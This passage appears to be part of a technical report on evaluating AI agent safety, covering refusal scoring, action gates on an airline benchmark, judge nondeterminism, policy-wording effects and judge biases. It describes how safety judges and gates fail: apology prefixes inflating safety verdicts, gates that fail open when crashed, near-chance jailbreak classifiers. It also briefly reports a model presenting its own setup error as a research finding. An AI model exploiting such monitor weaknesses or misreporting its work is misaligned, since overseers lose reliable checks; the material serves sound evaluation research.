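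These errors can change a study's conclusions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) first scored refusals with a keyword list, then rescored the same 11,622 replies with a model judge. Cohen's kappa between the two methods was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword list would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the rate at which information leaked from parts of a divided task was 39.3% by the keyword list and 4.4% by the judge. The judge can also be wrong. A second model gave the same label on 94.7% of a sample, but two models can share a mistake.

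Even a perfect count of refusals may be a poor measure of danger. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxic proteins and used biological software to screen the results. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of each model's outputs passed every screen for plausibility and predicted toxicity. Some models that refused nothing produced almost no plausible proteins. The refusal rate was informative only at the top of the range, where the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had pass rates of 1.1% or less.

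### Output format and multiple-choice questions

A format check shows whether a program can read an output, but researchers must decide how to treat unreadable outputs. Gringras counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe. This rule makes sense for a system that needs a usable answer, but it mixes formatting faults with unsafe choices. Under the rule, Claude Opus 4.6's safety score was 14.7 percentage points lower in one setup than when the model answered directly. Leaving out the unreadable answers reduced the difference to 10.7 points, so the rule accounted for about 4 points of it.

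The program that extracts an answer from a reply can also be wrong. In a side experiment, Gringras used a pattern that searched for any single capital letter, so it read the pronoun in "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. One software framework encouraged long replies and another encouraged single letters, so the bug widened the gap between their scores on a set of factual questions to 48 points. Restricting the pattern to the letters A to E cut the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw replies beside their scores.

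A more deliberate way to make an answer readable is to recast an open question as multiple choice. This lets a program mark the answer against a key, but it changes what the model has to do. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms, with these pooled results:

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
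| Not deferring to the user's opinions (sycophancy) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Factual knowledge about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format also changed which model looked safest. GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice sycophancy test, 57.1% to 42.1%, but Opus 4.6 did better on the open-ended version, 75.0% to 60.0%. One possible reason is that multiple choice shows the model the flattering answer, while the open-ended version requires it to come up with its own.

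A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judge marked the open-ended ones, so the gaps between the two formats could come from the models' behaviour, the marking, or both. Another model checked 30 of the open-ended bias answers and did not find the judge too lenient, but no person re-marked them. The experiment therefore can't show which format measures safety better. The online shop's customers never give its agent a list of options, so a multiple-choice score would need separate evidence that it predicts how the agent behaves in conversation.

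Gringras's main experiment, with six models and 60,112 scored replies, shows how a system can alter the question that a check relies on. It compared models answering directly with models run through scaffolds, which are programs that add extra steps. One scaffold, called map-reduce, splits each question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the results. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. Some of this drop probably reflects missing answer options rather than less safe behavior. In a traced sample, half of the original questions contained answer options, but only 8 of the 423 prompts for the separate parts did. When Gringras restored the options on a set of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

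### Unit tests and static analysis

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. *AgentTrustCI* applies the same idea to recordings of an agent's tool calls. In one of its cases, a user asks for details of a product and the rules allow only a direct lookup. The agent searches the catalogue first, then looks the product up and gives a correct answer. Checks on the answer and on the permitted tools both pass, and only a check on the order of calls rejects the recording. In strict mode, that check requires the exact sequence, so it also rejects harmless detours. Its relaxed mode allows extra calls in between, whether or not they are harmless.

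Together, the checks in *AgentTrustCI* classified all 55 test cases correctly, including 30 with deliberate faults. Its author wrote both the cases and the rules, and arranged for each of three groups of checks to catch ten of the faults. The result shows that the program works as intended, which is what a regression suite tests, but it does not measure how many unforeseen faults the checks would catch. The recordings used as test cases also did not come from a live agent.

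Unit tests can also be faulty. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give a model a real bug to repair and use the project's tests to check whether the repair works. A test that requires a function name the bug report never mentions will reject correct repairs that use a different name. If the tests cover only the reported example, they can pass a repair that works for nothing else. To find either fault, someone has to compare the tests with the bug report and read some of the repairs.

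Static analysis examines code without running it. The shop's team could use it to block any change that makes the agent's code write directly to the orders table instead of using an approved function. It can decide this conclusively for calls that appear plainly in the code, but it can miss code that assembles the function's name while running or loads instructions from a file. Computer scientists have proved that no analyser can correctly predict the behaviour of every program, so designers have to accept some missed faults, some false alarms or both. A strict type checker, for instance, can rule out a whole class of errors, but only by rejecting some programs that would have run safely.

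### Checking an action before it happens

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested rules that take a proposed action and the current database as input. They used the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-bench*, in a version that corrects labelling errors that had capped agents' scores. The airline's tools check that a request is well formed but not that the policy allows it. If an agent asks to cancel a booking against policy, the tool cancels it and reports no error. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

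They placed four gates between the agent and the tools:

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

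Each gate is a short program that reads the database but can't change it. If a gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, as the agent, the gates raised success from 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) to 105 of 250 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A replication with 15 new random seeds per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, a measure of consistency, rose even more, from 8.0% to 26.0%.

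Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. A block did not always lead to success. In one case, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

There is less evidence that the gates help stronger models. With gpt-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% when the gates were added, but the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment. The gates still blocked at least one change in 43 of 250 attempts, because the changes broke the encoded rules or because the gates wrongly flagged them. On three tasks where the gates blocked changes, the model did worse than it did without them.

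Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy, but they chose and tested them on the same tasks. They did not test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work equally well. The agent also receives an explanation of what to avoid with each block, and this may account for some of the benefit.

### Auditing each gate

Reddy and colleagues also checked the gates' individual decisions, including those of a fifth gate for basic-economy fares that they left out of the final four. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action. They then removed each gate in turn from the set of five:

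| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Reading | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

All five gates are deterministic, and an auditor could reproduce every decision from their code. Yet 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong. The gate's consistency makes the fault easier to diagnose, but it will keep blocking the same legitimate changes until someone fixes it.

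The cancellation gate's 161 blocks were all correct, but even if they had been independent, that record would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%. They weren't independent, because they came from repeated runs of the same 50 tasks. The audit also examined only blocked actions, so it can't show how many forbidden actions the gates let through.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. The last column is only weak evidence for this. Removing that gate lowered success by only 2 points, and removing the passenger gate, which was right every time, raised it by 4. The interval around the main result extends more than 8 points on either side, so differences this small could easily be noise. The precision figures are a better reason to keep the cancellation gate and rewrite the baggage gate.

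### Which rules a gate can decide

This method works only for rules that are decidable from state, meaning that a program can apply them using only the proposed call and the records available at that moment. "Do not change the number of passengers" is one such rule. A program could not apply "Make an exception if the customer has a good reason" this way, because someone has to judge the reason. Reddy and colleagues exclude rules that require legal interpretation, human judgement or the resolution of an ambiguity.

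When a rule meets the condition, a gate can prevent some kinds of deception from succeeding. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without them did so at most once in 16. The gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims, so it would not help if the record were false.

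Some rules become decidable if the team changes what the system records. At the shop, a customer's confirmation of a return exists only in the conversation. If customers had to press a button to confirm and the shop stored the time and the items, a gate could refuse any return without a matching record. A judge or a person would still need to read the conversation to check whether the agent had described the return accurately before the customer pressed the button.

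A gate also has to catch errors that the tools don't already reject. In *τ²-bench*'s retail tasks, the tools themselves reject many forbidden changes, and adding gates lowered success from 40 of 64 attempts to 37. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of this small drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests. On another tool-use benchmark, a gate that checked calls against the list of valid tools blocked nothing in 200 cases, because the agents' mistakes were mostly well-formed calls in the wrong order.

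When a gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed and record the error, which engineers call failing open. This prevents a programming mistake from blocking legitimate work, and it does little harm in a benchmark. In a live system, every forbidden action that coincides with a crash becomes a false pass, and an attacker who learns how to cause crashes can bypass the gate. For judges, *AgentTrustCI* recommends the more cautious approach of sending a missing or malformed verdict to a person and never counting it as a pass. That is the better default for actions that are hard to undo. After a crash, the shop could hold a large refund until someone has investigated, but still let the agent correct a delivery note.

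## Why a judge's verdict changes when the evidence has not

The shop's team still needs a judge for questions its rules can't settle, but the judge's verdict on a saved transcript can change. The model generates its words partly at random, and the server's arithmetic varies slightly with its workload. The verdict can also change when people reword the prompt or developers replace the model.

### Random sampling

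A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one at random. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it favours the most likely tokens more strongly.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much this matters. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks, ranging from coding to ethics. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1 and chose answer A, answer B or a tie. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

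flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of runs)

The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were 4% and 6%, because a minority of tasks accounted for most of the flips. Each judge had eight tasks with flip rates above 20%. One task reached 56%, which is possible because there were three possible verdicts.

The flip rate, which is the share of runs that give the minority verdict, understates how often a rerun would change the verdict, because the first run may have given the minority verdict. If a judge passes a conversation in 80% of runs, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Yagubyan uses the mean flip rate to estimate that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but the same calculation on Yagubyan's figures for each task gives an average of about 18%.

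Yagubyan resampled the recorded verdicts and estimated that a majority vote needs 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, averaged over all tasks. For the 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, even 50 runs were not enough. The 50-run verdict is only the judge's most common answer, and the study had no gold labels to show how often that answer was right.

Both judges are small, older models from one company, and Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. The judges' average scores for the two sets of answers were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Verdicts would probably be steadier in a gate where most cases are clear passes or clear failures.

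Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would then seem to change its verdict about half the time, even if it were deterministic. The paper uses "A" in one place for the answer shown first and in another for GPT-4o-mini's answer, so it is unclear whether order effects count towards the flip rate.

In a second experiment, at temperature zero, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A lower temperature would not remove a preference for the first answer, so if the answers were still in random order, most of GPT-4o-mini's flips came from sampling. The result for GPT-4.1-mini is harder to interpret because one of its tasks still had a flip rate of 50%, which is what a judge that always chose the first answer would produce.

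### Arithmetic at temperature zero

On most servers, the same prompt can produce different replies even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the main cause to how servers group requests.

Computers store these probabilities with limited precision and round as they add. With three significant digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250. The total of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits long sums differently depending on the batch size. As a result, the judge's token probabilities depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server.

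Thinking Machines Lab shows that the same matrix multiplication gives identical results 1,000 times in a row if the batch stays the same. Parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order are therefore mostly not the reason a language model's verdict changes, although this is a common explanation.

The researchers also asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

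These effects matter most when no next token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that gives its verdict a probability near 1 should rarely change it for this reason. However, a judge that writes out its reasoning first selects many tokens before the verdict, and a different word early on can lead to a different argument.

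Engineers can remove the variation with batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown explains why few live services use such methods.

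Speed matters less for a gate than for live chat, as it does in debugging, so a team that runs its own judge could probably accept a check that takes a third longer. But a team that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't control the server's batches.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws, makes the sampling repeatable, while batch-invariant software makes the arithmetic repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode does both, so it can repeat a reply even above temperature zero. An auditor may still need the same type and number of processors, because *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that these also affect a model's output.

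### The wording of the policy

Yagubyan tested two prompts that asked for the same comparison, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Wording may not explain all five changes, because the second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, and 20 runs per prompt are too few to reliably identify the majority verdict when the judge is closely split.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated the effect of a policy's wording from rerun noise. They gave judges a six-point safety policy and up to 500 records of agents' behaviour from two public collections, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Another model rewrote the policy in three ways meant to preserve its meaning: changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three people compared each rewrite with the original on six aspects, such as which exceptions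 apply and who has to justify an action. The researchers kept a rewrite only if all three people found all six aspects unchanged.

Each judge also read the original policy three times at temperature zero. Weng and colleagues define rerun noise as the share of pairs of these runs that disagree, and subtract it from the share of verdicts that change under a rewrite:

excess flip rate = flips under a rewrite − rerun noise

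In a separate test, they switched between a strict policy, which told the judge to call doubtful cases unsafe, and a lenient one, which told it to lean towards safe. The results for five judges were:

| Judge | Rerun noise | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
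| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips also happen when nothing changes, so without subtracting those, it would have looked very sensitive to wording. The paper's headline figure of 9.1% is for DeepSeek when exceptions moved to the front. Gemini reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed. It also often returned replies that the program could not read, and counting them all as flips would raise its overall excess from 7.6% to 26.6%.

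In one record, an agent republished copyrighted material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labelled the behaviour safe in all three runs with the original policy. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or put its exceptions first, DeepSeek labelled the same behaviour unsafe because the agent had not checked that it was authorised to use the material.

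Some of the rewrites may change the meaning slightly. In a worked example of the synonym method, "authorization" becomes "consent", but a manager can authorize a disclosure that the customer has not consented to. So some of the excess flips may be reasonable responses to these changes.

Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. For the four smaller judges, 397 of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. For every judge, the policy switch changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did beyond rerun noise. These figures come from Weng and colleagues, but they contradict the paper's conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones.

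The size of the response to the policy switch is more worrying, because a judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but change far too many of them. ASSEBench has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient one, and Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the two agree. The switch changed between 30% and 68% of the four smaller judges' verdicts on clear records. Not every such change was a mistake, since the human labellers worked from different instructions.

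### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues also tested two kinds of rewrite that deliberately shifted the policy's emphasis. Across all five kinds, 18% to 43% of the smaller judges' flips happened on clear records under equivalent rewrites, and the researchers call these flips unreasonable. The rewrites that moved exceptions might make some obligations more prominent. Without those rewrites, the range is 15% to 34%.

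These figures are shares of flips, not of all verdicts, and they include rerun noise, meaning verdicts that change when the same policy is run again. For GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model than the other four, 31% of flips were unreasonable, even though equivalent rewrites changed no more of its verdicts than rerunning the original policy did. Random flips would have given a share of about 40%, because three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and two-thirds of the model's labelled records were clear. Its unreasonable flips were probably mostly rerun noise, which better policy wording would not remove.

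Even policy text with no bearing on safety can change a verdict. When version numbers and review notes were added to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the smaller judges' verdicts changed, and 35 of the 43 changes went from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes were also rerun noise. Still, a team that keeps a revision history at the top of its policy might want to remove that history before giving the file to the judge.

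Weng and colleagues propose publishing such results on a Judge Card, a standard report that could serve as evidence in an audit. The card records the judge's version, the policy, the date, the temperature and how the program reads replies. It also lists the rerun noise, the excess flips, the response to stricter and more lenient policies, the share of unreasonable flips and the number of unreadable replies. Three of these measures are combined into a score from 0 to 1, but the researchers chose the weights themselves, and the separate figures are more informative.

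A card for one policy may be a poor guide to another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges under the first policy, at 1.1%, and the highest under a second policy, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku's rate was 3.6% under the first and 0.5% under the second. Cards can also go out of date. When the researchers later collected new verdicts from models with the same names, DeepSeek's share of unreasonable flips fell from 43% to 29%. They suggest that providers may have updated the models.

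### Changing the judge model

Different models often disagree about the same evidence. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of 29 tasks. In the policy study, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of records.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 on four sets of human judgments. The only reliable improvement between neighbouring models was from the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next, with 4 billion. This step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set of deliberately tricky comparisons. No step between MiniMax releases made a statistically significant difference.

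Two judges with similar accuracy can give different verdicts on the same cases. If each is right 85% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 30% of cases, provided they make their mistakes on different ones. Yang and colleagues point out that when a score changes after a change of judge, accuracy alone cannot show why. The new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or return replies that the program reads differently.

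Sometimes the verdict changes because a new version of the model is much harsher. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 recommended accepting was 52 percentage points lower than the share for Opus 4.6. The drop between two Gemini versions was 53 points on 60 submissions. Rerunning the same version on a sample of 24 papers changed at most five verdicts. When told to give accepting scores to roughly the top 30% of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

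To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the criticisms alone. It put 35% to 38% of the older version's reviews on the accepting side, compared with 1% of the newer version's. Much of the change therefore came from what the newer model wrote about the papers, not only from how it scored them.

On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A safety check with a pass mark would have the same problem as peer review. A team that kept its pass mark after such an upgrade could find most of its builds blocked.

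Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

| What changes | What the team sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The level of the scores | Scores rise or fall but keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
| The order of the items | Some items overtake others | Rescore the items |
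| The ability to tell items apart | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed from the previous version. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the fault. It could also still tell better code reviews from worse ones, and paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores on proposals. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on known examples are enough to identify the kind of change before a new judge decides anything.

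A team can also change judges without knowing it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that providers can point an existing model name at a different version, and that the software serving the model may also change. An edited prompt can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to tell whether a change in scores came from the system or the judge. It simulated a silent policy update by telling the judge to penalise every error and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided.

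### Repeatable verdicts and arbitrary choices

A team that runs its own judge can fix the seed, the prompt, the model version and the server's arithmetic so that the judge always returns the same verdict on the same transcript. An engineer can then rule out judge noise when a build fails, and an auditor can reproduce the result. But the verdict might still change if the policy were replaced with an equally good wording.

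Suppose the shop's returns policy can be worded in ten equivalent ways. With everything else fixed, the judge passes a transcript under six of the wordings and fails it under four. If the team happens to choose one of the six, the transcript passes on every run, so rerunning the judge doesn't show that a different wording might have blocked the release.

Suppose a judge passes a transcript under six of ten prompt wordings, including the one chosen for the check. If a repetition can use any of the ten wordings, the transcript's true score is 0.6 and the choice of wording contributes error. If a repetition means running the chosen prompt again, the true score is 1 and the effect of wording no longer counts as error. Fixing the random seed likewise stops sampling variation from counting as error. A transcript that would pass in 60% of random draws then always passes or always fails, depending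 on an arbitrary choice of seed.

A pinned judge therefore has the same weakness as a text pattern that searches for the word "refund". This weakness matters more when the verdict decides whether a particular transcript is safe than when the team is only comparing two versions of its agent and the chosen wording makes the judge equally harsh towards both.

Before settling on a prompt, the team should run the judge on saved transcripts under several equivalent wordings. If the verdict on a transcript changes with the wording, a person should review that transcript, and perhaps the policy as well. The team will have to repeat this work when it changes models, which may be soon. Guo counts five versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026.

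## Errors that judges repeat

The case for giving the shop a judge has so far relied on hypothetical figures from the worked example, where true-score validity was 0.90 for the judge and 0.55 for the database rule. A real judge's true score includes every mistake it repeats whenever it reads a certain kind of conversation. If those mistakes are large enough, the rule is more valid than the judge as well as more reliable.

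### How a repeated error looks like consistency

It helps to split the true score into the score that a conversation deserves under the policy, S, and the judge's bias on that conversation, B:

observed score = deserved score + bias + random error, or X = S + B + E

Averaging more runs brings the team closer to S + B, not to S.

A constant bias does little harm once the team knows about it. A judge that gives every conversation one point too many still ranks them correctly, and the team can raise the pass mark by a point. A bias that affects only some conversations is worse, because the reliability formula counts the differences created by the bias as real differences between conversations.

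Suppose the deserved scores and the random errors each have a variance of 2. Reliability is then 0.50, and the judge's scores correlate 0.71 with the deserved ones. Now suppose the judge also gives higher scores for courtesy, which adds a bias with a variance of 2, and that courtesy is unrelated to following the policy in this batch. Reliability rises to 4/6, or 0.67, while the correlation with the deserved scores falls to 0.58. A team that measured only the agreement between runs would conclude that the judge had improved.

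### Apologies and other surface features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 for this kind of bias. Trained annotators had compared 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm. The researchers then altered replies in ways that should not affect their safety, such as adding an apology and a refusal before a reply that went on to do what the user had asked.

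Their first test paired each reply with a copy of itself that added an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the copy safer. The apology's net win rate, meaning wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, was about 98%. Other researchers often quote this figure, which measures how consistently the judge favors the apology when two replies are otherwise identical. It doesn't measure how much the judge values the apology, because a judge that valued it at a tenth of a point could produce the same result.

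A second test came closer to ordinary use. The judge compared replies from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. The table gives the resulting change in that model's win rate for six of the judges, with the effect of swapping the order of the replies for comparison:

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate from an apology | Change in win rate from being shown first |
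|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

Fifteen points is far less than 98, but it is enough to reverse many comparisons between models. It is also much larger than the half-point change in win rates from noise when the researchers reran GPT-4 Turbo at temperature zero. The rerun changed 5.7% of verdicts, but changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The apology mostly pushed verdicts in the same direction, so averaging over hundreds of pairs did not remove its effect.

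Some suspected biases turned out to be small. Rewriting a reply to be longer changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. Earlier studies found that judges prefer long answers, but the longer answers in those studies may also have contained more information. Adding a fake citation to a reply made several judges favour it slightly less. A team therefore can't tell from published lists of biases which ones its own judge has.

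Agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem. The judges matched the majority human label in 62% to 71% of comparisons. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company, but they were not consistently harder to sway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why agreement can miss the problem with a hypothetical set of gold labels in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would score well on that set. Exposing such a judge requires unsafe replies with apologies and safe replies without them.

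The size of the effect may be different in a gate. Most gates assess one transcript at a time, so the order of two replies doesn't matter, and a shift in win rate can't be converted directly into a number of false passes. The models studied are also old. But the shop's agent often apologises to customers, whether or not it asks them to confirm a return, so the team should check that apologies don't affect its own judge's verdicts.

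### Preference for the judge's own work

Developers often use a company's latest model both to run an agent and to judge it. This is risky if models score text like their own too generously. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it.

A model judge that prefers its own work is biased only if that work is no better than the alternatives, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to identify the bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs, and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of employees. None of the six recent models met that standard, so a model that rated its own work on these tasks above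 a competent employee's would be biased.

An earlier round of the project suggests one way such a bias could arise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a chart that Claude Fable 5.1 crammed with too much information, where a human designer had made a simple one. A model that fills a chart because it mistakes detail for quality would probably also prefer the crowded chart as a judge. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A judge that also failed to see that the limit caused the failures would accept that finding.

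These were not safety tasks, but the same thing could happen at the shop. If the agent skips the confirmation because its underlying model misreads the returns policy, a judge built on that model may misread it the same way. That false pass would recur on every run. A judge from another company may help, although models trained on one another's outputs can also share tendencies.

### Replies produced under attack

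Safety researchers also use judges to count successful jailbreaks. They usually validate a judge on a fixed set of labelled replies, then apply it to new attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested whether the judge's accuracy carries over.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and sent them to four open models, both directly and with four automated attack methods. Some methods reworded the request, and others altered it in ways that can make the reply garbled or odd. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful and compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier published with HarmBench.

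People rated 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, according to the paper's counts. That makes 22% harmful, but the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. The counts are more credible because the paper also reports fewer replies at higher harm ratings.

A judge that called everything harmless would have been right 78% of the time on this collection. To remove that advantage, Schwinn and colleagues drew a set of 2,746 replies in which half the replies for each combination of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged only slightly higher, at 57% by one of the paper's figures and 53% by another.

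Accuracy depended on the combination of attack, model and topic. When requests were sent directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma-27B. A single published accuracy figure for the classifier would not show this difference.

Changing the threshold would not have helped JailJudge, because its scores contained little information about harm. The researchers calculated how often it scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would do this half the time. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge did it between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

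The judges also made the same mistakes. On replies that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If the judges' errors had been independent, that accuracy would have stayed at about 54%. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

These errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies it produces, and one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless replies, 10,000 harmless replies would produce about ten false alarms. On one model, this attack seemed to be the most successful, but it became the least successful when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

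### How far the near-chance result extends

The main result applies to an unusually difficult set of replies. Labelling every reply would have cost too much, so the researchers first ran another judge, a model fine-tuned to score jailbreaks, and had people label only the replies it flagged as harmful. This removed almost all the plain refusals, which are easy for any judge to classify. Most of the remaining replies looked harmful, and the four judges had to identify which ones actually were.

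Restricting the range of cases lowers accuracy for the same reason that it lowers reliability. The four judges would probably have scored much higher than 57% if they had been tested on all the replies the attacks produced. The study is most informative about replies that reach a person after a first judge has flagged them. It cannot show how many harmful replies the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

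The four judges are also older, specialised classifiers, not current general-purpose models given a detailed policy. The labels recorded whether the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, so a judge designed to assess whether a reply would be useful to a criminal might reasonably give different labels. Still, a developer who chose one of these classifiers for its published agreement with people would have been badly misled about its performance on this material.

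### Explicit harm and regulated advice

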